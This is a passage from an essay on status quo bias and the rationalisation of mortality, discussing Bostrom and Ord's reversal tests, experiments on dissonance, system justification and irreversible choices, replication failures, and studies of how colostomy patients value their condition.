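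*Reversal test*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a variant with the same structure as Yudkowsky's argument. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an "experience machine" that could give people any experiences they liked. Many philosophers took people's reluctance to connect as decisive evidence that good experiences are not all that matters in a life. Adam Kolber and Joshua Greene independently asked whether people who were already connected would disconnect. Most people were expected to say no to both questions, and experiments by Felipe De Brigard and Dan Weijers largely confirmed this. Some of the reluctance to connect therefore seems to be reluctance to change.

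To test the bat argument, we must also ask people who have always been hit whether they would stop the blows if they could. Most surely would, even if they had praised the blows before. They would then agree with people who are not hit that a life without bats is better, and status quo bias could not explain that agreement. If mortals would decline immortality and immortals would decline mortality, each group would be preferring its existing state, as the electricity customers did.

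### Sixty, eighty and a hundred and twenty years

Bostrom and Ord suggest applying their test to the length of healthy life. Someone who thinks it would be bad if people lived in good health to 120 instead of 80 will almost certainly also think it bad if they lived only to 60. She then has to explain why 80 is better than both.

With steps this large, she can easily answer that the best length might be 90 years. Bostrom and Ord concede that their test is less decisive for big changes, because a wide range is more likely to contain an optimum. But this answer commits her to supporting ten more years. To oppose any extension, she has to hold that both 79 and 81 years would be worse than 80.

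The US President's Council on Bioethics, chaired by Leon Kass, came close to this question in its report *Beyond Therapy*. After listing its worries about longer lives, the council wondered whether lifespans had already become too long. It said it "would not favor rolling back the average lifespan", though it denied that the present average was ideal. Bostrom and Ord complain that it then dropped the subject. They wanted to know whether its members thought the present lifespan exactly right, or would have changed their minds.

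Ordinary people sometimes put the best length of life above 80. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* (Savulescu, 2025) describes a survey of 198 Britons who chose between imaginary future populations. Sixty-nine per cent preferred 2 million people living 100 years to 64 million living 75. They began to favour larger populations over longer lives only when lifespans reached about 150 years. Although they were judging other people's lives rather than their own, attachment to present lifespans alone would not produce that answer.

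A defender of present lifespans could try any of the four replies that Bostrom and Ord consider on behalf of opponents of enhancement.

She could appeal to evolution. If the human heart worked better at another size relative to the body, natural selection would probably have produced that size. This reply works poorly for lifespan, because evolution favours traits that spread genes, whether or not they make anyone's life go well. A life expectancy of about 80 is also recent. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) point out in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* that most people through most of history lived substantially less than 40 years. She could switch to the maximum lifespan, which has changed much less, but she would still have to show that natural selection produced a maximum that is good for us.

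Transition costs are a more promising reason to keep the existing state. Metric units might be better for the United States, but switching could still be unwise because it is expensive. A sudden jump in lifespan to 120 years would similarly upset pensions and careers. Bostrom and Ord, writing about intelligence, reply that transition costs occur once while the benefits last. Any lasting harm to society is a separate objection. Americans have also adapted to thirty extra years of life expectancy in a century, which suggests that a gradual change would be manageable.

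A third reply is that longer lives are risky. If the possible losses are much greater than the possible gains, caution is sensible even if 80 is not the best length. But uncertainty alone does not favour keeping lifespans as they are, since the results could also be better than anyone expects. *"Post-Protean" Public Health and the Geroscience Hypothesis* (2024) applies this to drugs against ageing. Some critics would never test them on healthy people, because they say ageing isn't a disease. The paper calls this a bias towards the "aging status quo", because ageing is the main risk factor for most diseases and leaving it alone is also dangerous.

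The fourth reply is a person-affecting view, on which we should benefit people who exist or will exist anyway, and have no general reason to create new people with better lives. This can count against engineering cleverer children, but it is a weak objection to longer life, which benefits people who already exist. A defender might object that someone who lived long enough would become a different person. Bostrom and Ord answer a similar worry about intelligence by pointing out that children change profoundly as they grow up, and no one thinks this is bad for them.

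The American bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel gave a more direct answer in a 2014 essay explaining why he hoped to die at 75. He argued that people's minds and bodies then decline until the remaining years burden them and those who love them. This explains why a life of 60 years would be too short and one of 95 too long. But the age he thinks best depends on when decline sets in, so this argument is no objection to 120 years of good health. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy-Five* (2025) disputes the essay.

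Kass could avoid the test by praising mortality without defending any particular length of life. Bostrom and Ord offer their test only for things that vary by degree, and mortality is a yes-or-no matter. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that the test is useful in even fewer cases. One way to apply it to mortality is to vary the yearly risk of death. At a constant risk of 1 in 1,000, people would live about 1,000 years on average, and at 1 in a million, about a million years. Someone who welcomes every reduction except the last one, to zero, is defending mortality alone, but someone who opposes any reduction from today's level has to explain why today's risk is the best one.

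### Poisoned water

Bostrom and Ord's second test, the double reversal test, starts with a chemical that gets into the water supply, cannot be removed, and causes mild brain damage. Scientists have just developed a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence enough to cancel the damage, and it seems obvious that people should take it. Many years later, the chemical is about to disappear. If nobody intervenes, everyone will become cleverer than people were before the contamination.

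Pouring in more poison to prevent this would be absurd. But the outcome is the same as if people had taken the therapy when the water was clean. Bostrom and Ord conclude that anyone who would refuse to add the poison has a strong reason to favour the therapy today.

"The status quo" can mean the present level of intelligence or whatever happens if nobody intervenes, and the story separates the two. People act to protect the present level when the poison arrives, but let it rise when the poison leaves. Anyone who declines to add poison has presumably already allowed for transition costs and risk, so the four replies are weaker against this test.

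In a thought experiment about length of life, a disease cuts healthy life expectancy from 80 years to 40. Nearly everyone would want a treatment that brought it back to 80 by permanently slowing ageing. If the disease later died out, treated people could expect to reach 120. Someone who thinks living to 120 is worse than living to 80 should apparently want to preserve the disease or, as Bostrom and Ord suggest, get people to smoke heavily.

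She can fairly answer that deliberately making people ill wrongs them, so she can refuse to do it and still think that their lives will be too long. Bostrom and Ord set such moral constraints aside and compare only the consequences, but it is hard to ignore that a deadly disease kills people when judging intuitively whether to spread it. People may also prefer harms they allow to harms they cause, in which case the second stage of the story replaces one bias with another.

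A milder version avoids some of this. Suppose each new generation needs its own treatment. Once the disease has gone, she could stop offering the treatment to newborns, so that they live to 80 as people used to. If she would stop, her view is consistent, and she would have to justify it to the newborns. If she wouldn't, she should probably welcome the treatment now.

### Valuing what already exists

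Under these tests, the mere fact that something exists is no reason to keep it. In *Rescuing conservatism*, the political philosopher Cohen (2011) disagreed. He defended a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. People can value a thing as the particular thing it is, or because of its special relation to them. He also thought that we must accept some things as given.

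Pugh and colleagues illustrate the first idea with a hypothetical case in which Michelangelo could have destroyed his *David* and used its rare material to make an even more beautiful statue. On Cohen's view, he should have kept *David*, because treating it as replaceable means caring only about the amount of beauty in the world and not about the statue itself.

The bias has a limit, which Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, writes as a formula. If x is the value of the existing thing, y the value of its replacement and Δ(x) the extra weight that x gets for existing, then we should replace it only when

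y − x > Δ(x).

Suppose the old statue is worth 100 and gets an extra 20 for existing. Replacing it with a new statue worth 110 would be a mistake, since we would lose 120 to gain 110. Bader objects that the new statue will deserve a similar extra weight once it exists. Looking back, we would have lost 120 and gained 130, so the same swap would be an improvement.

Mortals and immortals could disagree in this way. Each group would have some reason to keep its own way of life, even if the other were slightly better, without having to invent one. An immortal's refusal to become mortal would then be reasonable, but it would be weak evidence that mortality is bad. Quigley (2024) argues in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* that we have reason to preserve things because severing people's attachments to them is painful. On that account, the reason to keep eighty-year lives would fade as people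 grew up expecting to live to 120.

It is also unclear what a conservative about life should conserve. Pugh and colleagues argue that longer life preserves existing people, along with memories and abilities that ageing would otherwise take from them. Extending a life is like making a statue last longer, rather than destroying it to make a better one. A defender of mortality could reply that the valuable thing at risk is the existing pattern of human life, in which children grow up and take over from their parents. Both are reasonable things to want to preserve, but the people seem to have the stronger claim.

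Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, uses Cohen's idea to identify when favouring the status quo is irrational. Nebel defines the bias more neutrally than Bostrom and Ord, as a tendency to prefer a state of affairs because it is the status quo. The preference is irrational when no deeper reason supports it. For example, if a genie offered to make British drivers keep to the right, with new signs, new memories and no accidents, Parliament would seem to have no reason to insist on the left. If the change threatened something valuable in itself, Nebel thinks there would be some reason to resist it, though perhaps not a sufficient one.

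A person can also have good reasons to adopt a preference that are not reasons to think the preferred thing is good. Nebel discusses Erin, who fails as a dancer, becomes a painter and comes to prefer painting. The change may spare her years of frustration, but her peace of mind is no evidence that a painter's life is better than a dancer's. Similarly, if somebody lives more happily after making peace with mortality, that is no evidence that mortality is good.

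As Nebel stresses, Cohen's principle does not protect harms, so it gives the victims of the bat no reason to keep the blows. Mortality is harder to classify, because valuable customs have grown up around it, much as ancient Egypt had both the pyramids and slavery. Nebel believes that in most such cases the harm matters more than the valuable things people would lose by ending it. A defender of mortality who relies on Cohen still has to show that death is not a serious harm, or that the things that depend on it are valuable enough to make up for the harm.

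## Experiments and field studies on approving what cannot be avoided

Premise 1 of the bat argument is that people who are stuck with a harm come to praise it, whether or not it is good. Psychologists can't test this by hitting volunteers every week, but since the 1950s they have embarrassed people, given them electric shocks and told them that unwelcome changes were coming, and then asked for their opinions. Much of this work started from the theory of cognitive dissonance, which the American psychologist Leon Festinger published in 1957. Festinger thought that people resolve a clash between their thoughts by changing whichever one is easiest to change.

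### Suffering to join a dull group

Dissonance theory predicts that people who suffer to get something will overrate it, an effect psychologists call effort justification. Aronson and Mills (1959), in *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group*, tested this with 63 college women who had agreed to join a discussion group on the psychology of sex. They randomly assigned the women to three conditions. In the severe condition, women first had to pass an "embarrassment test" by reading twelve obscene words and two vivid sex scenes aloud to the experimenter. In the mild condition, they read five tamer words, such as "petting". The remaining women joined without a test.

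Every woman then listened through headphones to what she thought was the group talking. It was really a recording about the sexual behaviour of lower animals, which Aronson and Mills had made as dull as they could. The speakers mumbled, contradicted themselves and left sentences unfinished.

The women rated the discussion and the speakers on 17 scales running from 0 to 15. Their totals averaged 195.3 after the severe test, 171.1 after the mild one and 166.7 with no test. These differences are large for a psychology experiment. The severe group averaged about 0.7 standard deviations (a measure of how much individual scores vary) above the mild group, and about 1 above the women who took no test.

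The results look less dramatic on a single scale. The women who had read the obscene words gave an average rating of 11.5 out of 15, while those who had read nothing gave 9.8, which is already high for such a bad conversation. Aronson and Mills suggest that some women may have rated the speakers kindly to avoid criticising fellow students.

The women in the severe condition overrated the group they had joined. Aronson and Mills did not ask them whether reading obscenities to a stranger had been good for them. The researchers thought that a person can either decide the ordeal was not so bad or exaggerate what she got for it, and that playing down the ordeal becomes harder as it gets worse. If so, people who are hit on the head should find it hard to think well of the blows. They might instead overrate whatever they believe they gained from them, such as toughness. Effort justification could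 likewise lead people to exaggerate the supposed benefits of mortality without making them think well of dying.

The sex scenes may have caused this result simply by making the women more interested in hearing about sex. Harold Gerard and Grover Mathewson avoided this problem in *The effects of severity of initiation on liking for a group* (1966) by using electric shocks instead. Some women received the shocks as a test for joining a group, and others received them in what they thought was an unrelated experiment. Severe shocks improved the women's opinion of a dull discussion only when the shocks were a condition of joining.

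Kamau (2013), in *What does being initiated severely into a group do*, put 70 people through a severe or a mild initiation and gave about half of them a reward for finishing. The severe initiation did not make people identify more strongly with the group, although the effect of severity depended partly on the reward. A study with 35 people in each condition would usually detect a difference as large as the one Aronson and Mills found. However, Kamau measured how strongly people identified with the group, which is not quite the same as how much they liked its conversation.

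These experiments also differ from the bat in that the volunteers could refuse. Aronson and Mills told the women that nobody had to take the embarrassment test, and one woman declined it. On the usual understanding of dissonance, someone who chose to suffer for a worthless discussion has to explain her own foolishness to herself, which she would not have to do if others had forced her. Nobody chooses the weekly blow or mortality, so effort justification gives premise 1 little support.

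### Expected presidents and tuition fees

Later psychologists dropped the requirement of choice. In 1994 John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed system justification theory. Its first tenet, according to ISSEP's *Précis for A Theory of System Justification*, is that people have a motive, often unconscious, to defend the social, economic and political arrangements they live under. If this is right, people may rationalise things they had no part in bringing about.

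Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, tested whether people start to approve of an outcome they cannot avoid before it happens. In the week before the 2000 US presidential election, they gave 288 people in California a short survey that opened with a forecast from a supposed panel of experts. The five versions of the forecast ranged from a clear win for Al Gore to a clear win for George W. Bush.

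Republicans rated a Bush presidency as less desirable when Bush seemed likely to lose, a reaction commonly known as "sour grapes". They also rated a Gore presidency as more desirable when Gore seemed likely to win, which Kay and colleagues call a "sweet lemon" rationalisation. Democrats rated a Gore presidency as less desirable when he seemed likely to lose, but the rise in their ratings of a Bush presidency when he seemed likely to win fell just short of statistical significance. People who supported neither party did not adjust their ratings, presumably because they had less at stake.

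Republicans who expected Gore to win were slightly less unhappy about the prospect, but the forecasts did not turn anyone into a supporter of the other side. By the paper's figures, party affiliation explained about sixteen times as much of the variation in Bush's ratings as the forecast did.

In the second study, Kay and colleagues told 203 Stanford students that their tuition fees had a 20, 50 or 80 per cent chance of changing over the next three years. Some students read about a rise and others about a cut, and the change was either very large or very small. Students rated a very large rise as less undesirable the more likely it was, and a very large cut as less desirable the less likely it was. The probability of a very small change did not affect their ratings. This interaction between probability and size explained roughly 6 per cent of the variation that the other factors had left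 unexplained. Students rated cuts as much better than rises throughout.

A student could reach the same rating without rationalising. If she reads that the trustees think a large rise is 80 per cent likely because of the university's economic situation, she may reasonably infer that the university needs the money. The rise would then be less objectionable than one the trustees were unlikely to want.

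### Choices that nobody can undo

In *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) avoided this problem by varying only whether people could change their minds. They ran a small photography course at Harvard, in which each student printed two photographs that meant something to them and gave one away. Some students had a few days to swap, while for others the choice was final. Over those days, the students who could not swap came to prefer the print they had kept more strongly than did the students who could. The correlation between condition and change in preference was 0.45, which is sizeable, but the result comes from only 25 students. Gilbert and Ebert excluded one other student because she asked to swap.

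Students who knew that their choice was final might have chosen more carefully, so Gilbert and Ebert ran a second experiment. They had 60 students rank nine art posters and then choose between their third and fourth favourites. Only afterwards did the experimenter tell them whether they could exchange the poster. About fifteen minutes later, students who could not exchange it had moved it up their rankings by 0.7 of a place on average, while those who could had hardly moved it. The correlation this time was 0.37.

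Other students in both experiments predicted how they would feel and expected no effect. When Gilbert and Ebert described the poster study to another 89 students, two thirds said they would rather be in the group that could exchange.

This is decent evidence that being stuck with something can improve people's opinion of it. But the posters were pleasant to begin with, and the students had picked them. Gilbert and Ebert also argued that how much pleasure a thing gives depends partly on its owner, so a student who likes her poster more really is getting more out of it. On this view the satisfied students weren't making a mistake, and the change in their opinion is closer to adaptation than to rationalisation.

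The failed predictions also matter for premise 2, because an unharmed person who refuses a permanent condition probably isn't considering how far she would adjust to it. That makes her refusal weaker evidence about what living with the condition would be like. She could still be right to refuse, because people can adjust to things that remain bad for them.

### Leaving a small chance of escape

People often resent a restriction on their freedom, rather than rationalising it, and want the forbidden thing more. Psychologists call this reactance. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) suspected that people rationalise a restriction if it is certain to take effect and resist it if it might not.

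In the first experiment, 76 undergraduates read that, according to experts, lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. One group also read that the government had decided on lower limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A second group read that the law would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. A control group read nothing more. Students told that the law was certain viewed the lower limits more favourably than the control group did (a standardised coefficient of 0.26). Those told that it was merely likely viewed them less favourably (−0.18), though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Nearly all of the effect came from frequent drivers, among whom the coefficients were about 0.4 in each direction.

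In the second study, 258 Americans read about a ban on using phones while driving, set either in the United States or in India. When the ban was certain and would apply to them, they said that using a phone at the wheel mattered less to them. When it might fail, they said it mattered more, even if the chance of failure was "quite small". People who read about India showed neither reaction. This helps answer the objection to the tuition study that readers could infer that a law with no opponents is probably a good one, because they could have inferred the same about a law in India.

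Death is about as certain as anything, so on this evidence people should rationalise it. Believing they had even a slim chance of avoiding it should then make them resist it rather than accept it. That would fit de Grey's remark that making peace with ageing is sensible only while nobody can do anything about it. It might also explain why transhumanists, who think death might be escapable, object to it much more strongly than other people do. Or perhaps people who already objected strongly were more likely to become transhumanists.

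Several of the results only just pass the usual threshold for significance, and repeats of small studies like this one often find a weaker effect. The participants also did not have to invent a reason to approve of lower speed limits and phone bans, because both save lives.

Laurin and colleagues doubted that people would rationalise every restriction that was certain to take effect. They thought some might be too sudden or abhorrent, such as the American government announcing that it would arrange all marriages from now on. The first of the weekly beatings in Yudkowsky's town would surely be another example. If people came to praise the beatings, it would probably be those who had grown up with them.

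### The days before and after a change

Laurin studied the question outside the laboratory in *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), which compares people's attitudes just before and just after a change took effect. According to *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*, in the magazine Pacific Standard, she surveyed 29 San Franciscans before the city banned the sale of plastic water bottles and 50 the week after. The second group viewed the ban more favourably. But the groups were small and made up of different people, recruited through a Facebook advertisement, so they may have differed from the start.

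The second study is more interesting because it measured memory rather than approval. Ontario was about to ban smoking in parks and on restaurant patios, and Laurin asked smokers what share of their smoking they did in such places. She then asked them again, 127 of them two days before the ban and 121 two days after it. Those asked after the ban recalled smoking less in those places than they had first reported, while those asked just before it gave much the same figures as the first time. The smokers seem to have adjusted their memories so that the ban would be a smaller loss.

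In her third study, Laurin followed 621 Americans through the start of Donald Trump's first presidency. She preregistered the study, publishing her plan before she collected the data. Participants gave their opinions of Trump in December 2016, shortly before the inauguration in January, and within three days after it. In the last round, people were nearly twice as likely to have become more positive as more negative, so roughly a third of those whose opinions changed had become more negative.

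Laurin considered whether people had been pleasantly surprised. That seems unlikely in three days, and the shift also appeared among people who had preferred another candidate, people who disliked the president's performance at the inauguration, and people who said they had learned nothing new about him. In the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, she describes people tricking themselves into thinking that something they dislike is "not quite so bad", which falls short of deciding that it is good. The association's *Dreading Congestion Pricing* reports her view that people do not always rationalise their political situation and often say they intensely dislike it.

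People might also favour what exists without needing to make themselves feel better. In 2009 the psychologists Scott Eidelman, Christian Crandall and Jennifer Pattershall reported five studies of what they called the existence bias, a tendency to treat the mere existence of a thing as evidence that it is good. Participants rated an existing arrangement more favourably than an alternative. They also found a shape more attractive when told it was more common, though people have little reason to console themselves about a shape. The bias extended to how things tasted. The inference is often sensible, because practices that work badly tend to disappear. But it is a poor way to judge death, which would be just as common if it did nobody any good. Immortals could use the same faulty reasoning to conclude that living for ever is good.

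Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm (2025), in *Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation*, found a similar pattern on a much larger scale. People reacted more negatively to policies such as carbon taxes, car bans and vaccination mandates before they started than afterwards. The evidence came from existing surveys of 49,674 people and six preregistered experiments on 4,629 more. The researchers link the change to attention. People think about what they personally will lose before a policy starts, and think more about what society gains later. Pointing out the gains beforehand reduced the resistance.

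If that explanation is right, the later opinion may be better informed. A driver who comes to accept a car ban because the air is cleaner has noticed a benefit she had overlooked. So a shift in opinion after an unavoidable change does not by itself show rationalisation, even when it follows within days.

### The people with most to complain about

If people justify what they are stuck with to relieve discomfort, those who suffer most under a system should feel the most discomfort and might defend it most. Some system justification theorists predicted this. The psychologist Mark Brandt tested the prediction in 2013 with two long-running American surveys and the World Values Survey, which together covered 151,794 people. He compared higher- and lower-status groups on attitudes such as trust in government. Averaged across years and countries, the lower-status groups usually trusted the system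 less, or there was practically no difference. He also found little evidence of the predicted pattern in more unequal societies.

Brandt's result is evidence against a strong version of premise 1. If that version were true, we would expect townspeople who receive ten blows a week to praise them more than those who receive one. Brandt's surveys suggest that they would complain at least as much. A listener could therefore still learn something from their opinions about how badly the town treats them.

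However, lower-status people may still rationalise, since they might have complained even more without a motive to defend the system. Jost, in a later review of the theory, claims only that people defend existing arrangements "sometimes even at the expense of individual and collective self-interest". The theory's second tenet also allows the motive to vary in strength. This is a reasonable reply to Brandt, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because the strength of the motive can explain the result whether or not disadvantaged people defend the system.

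Other critics, including Chuma Owuamalam and Mark Rubin, think no separate motive is necessary. A poor person may support the system because she identifies with her country, or because she expects her group to do better under it. That expectation is a judgement about her prospects, and it could be right.

The survey evidence is also hard to apply to death. Poor people can see that others live better, which presumably feeds their discontent, but nobody can compare themselves with someone who doesn't die.

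A practical application of the theory has not held up well either. An earlier experiment suggested that people who like the status quo become more willing to protect the environment if they are told that doing so protects their way of life. Kim, Stanley and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with 567 people in *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* and found only patchy support.

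### Replications and an archive

Harry blames cognitive dissonance for people's praise of the truncheon, but some of the best-known evidence for dissonance has recently come into doubt. In induced compliance, the most common type of experiment, people write an essay against their own opinion. Some feel free to refuse and others do not. The theory predicts that those who felt free will shift their opinion further towards the essay's position, because they cannot tell themselves that somebody made them write it.

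Vaidis and Sleegers (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, reported results from 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. People who felt free to refuse to write an essay had much the same attitudes afterward as people who did not feel free. Both groups were closer to the view in their essay than people who had written about something neutral.

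This failure does less damage to the premise than it may seem to. Yudkowsky's argument requires people to change their minds about things they did not choose, and participants with little choice changed theirs about as much as those with more choice. But the experiment does not show why they did. Some may have found good arguments while writing their essays. They may also have wanted to seem consistent when they answered the questionnaire.

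Defenders of the theory objected to the replication. Sleegers and colleagues replied in *When replication fails* (2024) that much of the older literature relied on samples too small to be trustworthy. Jaubert, Fillon and colleagues (2026) found a similar reason for caution when they pooled 24 studies of a related effect in people who watched a member of their own group act inconsistently. The average effect was 0.41 standard deviations, but it fell to about 0.22 after a correction for journals' preference for positive results. No one has yet tested effort justification on the scale of the 39-laboratory replication. The original finding came from three groups of 21 women, so the true effect could easily be much smaller than 0.7.

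A founding story of dissonance theory comes from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), in which Festinger and two colleagues described a small group around Dorothy Martin, who had predicted that a flood would end the world and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. According to the book, when neither came, the believers grew more convinced and started to look for converts. A 2025 article by Thomas Kelly, based on newly opened archives, contradicts this account. Kelly found that the group had been seeking converts well before the predicted date, and that it soon broke up and Martin recanted. The researchers who had joined in secret had also influenced events, for example by inventing psychic messages. The group had been a famous example of people keeping a belief despite the evidence, but it seems that they mostly gave it up.

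Harry also traces the praise of death to fear. The best-known psychological account of this kind is terror management theory, which Jeff Greenberg, Sheldon Solomon and Tom Pyszczynski developed in the 1980s. On this theory, people control their fear of death by holding on to a worldview that gives their lives lasting significance. Reminding them of death should therefore make them defend that worldview harder. In a 1994 experiment, Americans who had written about their own death showed a stronger preference for an author who praised the United States over one who criticised it.

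A project called Many Labs 4 tried to repeat this finding in 17 laboratories, with 1,550 participants after exclusions. Reminding people of death had no reliable effect, whether or not the original researchers had advised on the procedure. Pyszczynski and others replied that many laboratories had tested fewer people than the plan required, and that an effect appeared in some analyses that followed the plan. A later reanalysis tried many ways of handling the data and still found evidence against the effect.

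Even a successful replication would have supported only part of Harry's argument. The Americans in the 1994 experiment defended their country, and nobody asked them whether death was a good thing. A frightened person could just as well defend a worldview that promises eternal life, as many religions do. Fear of death could explain why people hold on to comforting beliefs, but it does not imply that those beliefs will include praise of death.

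### How much rationalising the argument needs

None of these studies shows that people came to call a plain harm good. The Stanford students found a tuition rise less undesirable when it was likely, and Laurin's American participants became more favourable towards Trump without necessarily liking him. The women in the severe condition did praise something worthless, but so did the women who had suffered nothing, and none of them had to say anything in favour of the ordeal. The effects were smallest where people had little at stake, and larger among partisans, frequent drivers and students facing a very large change in fees. In that respect, death is a good candidate for this kind of effect, since everyone has a great deal at stake.

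Yudkowsky also claimed that the victims would invent reasons, but most of these experiments asked only for ratings. Kay and colleagues mention an exception, which is the study closest to Yudkowsky's wording. In 1991 William and Claire McGuire asked people to list desirable and undesirable consequences of various events. They expected people to list more good consequences for events that seemed likely, but found no such pattern. Kay and colleagues suspect that the events mattered too little, since one of them was a rise in ticket prices for sports matches.

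A rough calculation shows how far the measured effects fall short of what the bat argument requires. It assumes that a listener starts with even odds on whether a condition is good, and again that people praise 95 per cent of good conditions. It also assumes that without rationalising they would praise only 10 per cent of bad ones, that their opinions follow a bell curve, and that rationalising raises every opinion of a bad condition by the same amount.

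| Upward push, in standard deviations | Bad conditions that people praise | Chance that a praised condition is good |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 90% |
| 0.2 (a typical small effect) | 14% | 87% |
| 0.7 (severe against mild test) | 28% | 77% |
| 1.0 (severe test against none) | 39% | 71% |
| 2.6 | 91% | 51% |

If rationalising moved opinion by as much as the effect Aronson and Mills found, praise would still be fairly good evidence. To make praise nearly worthless as evidence, as the strong form of premise 1 requires, rationalising would have to move opinion by about two and a half standard deviations, and no study here comes close to that. The starting figure of 10 per cent is a guess, and a higher figure would reduce the shift required. If people would praise 30 per cent of bad conditions even without rationalising, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations would be enough.

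The effect may also be larger over a lifetime than it was in these studies. Gilbert and Ebert measured it fifteen minutes after people made an irreversible choice of poster, and Laurin's last survey came within three days of the inauguration. People have decades to get used to being mortal, and they grow up among others who have already done so. The effect could grow over that time, or it could level off after a few days, as it did with the photographs, where the students' preferences barely changed between the third day and the eleventh.

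## Patients, former patients and the healthy public

Studies of patients cover longer periods than these experiments, because the patients have lived for years with conditions that nearly everyone would refuse. Doctors later cure some of them, so researchers can put the same question to people who have a condition, people who used to have it and people who never did. No other evidence comes as close to asking both people who are hit with the bat and people who are not.

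People with serious illnesses and disabilities usually report that their lives go much better than outsiders would guess. Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger named this the disability paradox in 1999. According to *Adaptation and illness severity*, disabled people report being about as happy as everyone else. If premise 1 is right, many of them may have persuaded themselves that their lives go well. Barnes objects that this suspicion assumes disability is bad, but researchers can test parts of the suspicion without settling that dispute.

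### Paying in years

Health economists often compare conditions by time trade-off, which measures how bad a condition is by how many years of life a person would give up to be free of it. Suppose someone expects to live ten more years with a condition and would accept eight years in full health instead. She would give up 2 of her 10 years, so the condition has a value of

8 / 10 = 0.8.

Full health has a value of 1 and death a value of 0. Someone who would not give up a single day puts her condition at 1, and someone who would give up half her remaining life puts it at 0.5.

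Economists multiply these values by time to get quality-adjusted life years, which health services use to compare treatments. Ten years at 0.8 count as 8, so curing the condition for ten years gains 2, the same as giving somebody two extra years in full health. A low value therefore makes curing a condition look more worthwhile and keeping a patient alive with it look less worthwhile.

This scale measures how bad a condition is by how many years of life people would give up for a cure, so their answers always combine a view of the illness with a view of longer life. That matters when the question is about death. Someone who hoped to die at 75, as Ezekiel Emanuel did, might give up his eighties to cure even a mild condition, which would then seem terrible. Someone who wants every year she can get might refuse to give up any, and her condition would seem harmless.

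### Three answers about a colostomy

A colostomy is an operation that brings the bowel out through an opening in the abdomen so that waste collects in a bag. Some colostomies are permanent, but surgeons can reverse others. In *Misremembering colostomies?*, Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006) surveyed 195 people who had received a colostomy, 100 of whom no longer had one, and 567 members of the public. All of them valued life with a colostomy using time trade-off. Jeong and Cairns (2016) list the results in *Systematic review of health state utility values for economic evaluation*.

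| Group | Value of life with a colostomy | Years given up out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Current patients | 0.84 | 1.6 |
| Former patients | 0.64 | 3.6 |
| Members of the public | 0.63 | 3.7 |

Former patients would give up more than twice as much time as current patients to live without a colostomy. Although they had lived with one, they valued it about as low as people who had only imagined it.

The figures are what we would expect if the bat argument were right. People stuck with the bag think fairly well of it, while people who never had it or no longer have it think badly of it. This also resembles the reversal Elster expected of an adaptive preference, although Smith and colleagues compared different people rather than following the same people through the second operation. But several explanations fit the figures, and only one involves rationalising.

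### Why former patients might side with the public

Current patients may play down the bag because they have to live with it. Former patients no longer need to console themselves, so they would be the ones to trust. But if life with a colostomy were as bad as former patients think, current patients should be in noticeably worse spirits than other people. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had worked on the mug experiments, discussed the study in a lecture, *QALYs versus Experience* (Kahneman, 2008), and reported little or no difference in mood between the three groups. He accepted this finding, although he found it "almost impossible to believe".

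Smith and colleagues suspect instead that the former patients are mistaken, and that they may be relying on a theory about their years with a colostomy more than on memory. A woman who is relieved to have her bowel working again could easily infer that the bag must have made her miserable. Current patients seem to make a similar mistake. Kahneman notes that they remember being much happier before the operation than they probably were, judging by the moods of healthy people.

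Kahneman's research on memory makes such mistakes plausible. He describes two men who rated their pain every minute during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. One examination lasted 8 minutes, and the other lasted 22 and involved more pain at every level of intensity. But the man with the short examination remembered his as worse, because it ended at a very painful moment, while the pain in the long one tapered off. The average of the pain at the worst moment and at the end predicts well how people remember such an episode, and its length hardly matters. If people remember a colostomy in the same way, a frightening first week could outweigh several uneventful years in their memory.

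It is also possible that nobody is mistaken. Current patients may have learned to manage the bag and found clothes and work that suit it, in which case 0.84 is a fair value for someone who has had time to adjust. Former patients have lost those habits, and going back to a bag might really be worse for them than keeping one is for a current patient.

Kahneman's own explanation combines loss aversion with reference points, the states from which people judge gains and losses. Healthy people, including former patients, see a colostomy as a loss, while current patients would see a normal bowel as a gain. Current patients value life with a colostomy at 0.16 below full health, and former patients at 0.36 below. The ratio is about 2.3, close to the two-to-one ratio economists find between losses and gains of modest sums of money. The match is suggestive, but misremembering could have produced the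 same numbers.

The similar moods are the best evidence against rationalisation here, but they don't rule it out, because a person can be cheerful and still mistaken about how much she has lost.

### Permanent and reversible colostomies

The former patients may also have had a worse time than the current ones, because all of them had a colostomy that surgeons could reverse. In *Happily Hopeless* (2009), Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues followed patients at the University of Michigan for six months after they left hospital with a colostomy or an ileostomy, a similar operation on the small intestine. Thirty patients had a permanent opening and 41 had one that surgeons might later close. Anatomy mostly determines which kind a patient gets, so this comparison is closer to an experiment than most studies of illness.

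The patients rated their satisfaction with life from 1 to 7. They also placed themselves on a ladder from 0, the worst life possible for them, to 10, the best.

| Type of opening | Satisfaction after a week | Satisfaction after six months | Ladder after a week | Ladder after six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 4.06 | 4.52 | 5.57 | 6.89 |
| Reversible | 4.44 | 3.95 | 5.80 | 5.29 |

The improvement among patients with a permanent opening was statistically significant, but the decline among the others was not. Symptoms apparently did not cause the difference, since they were about equally troublesome in both groups.

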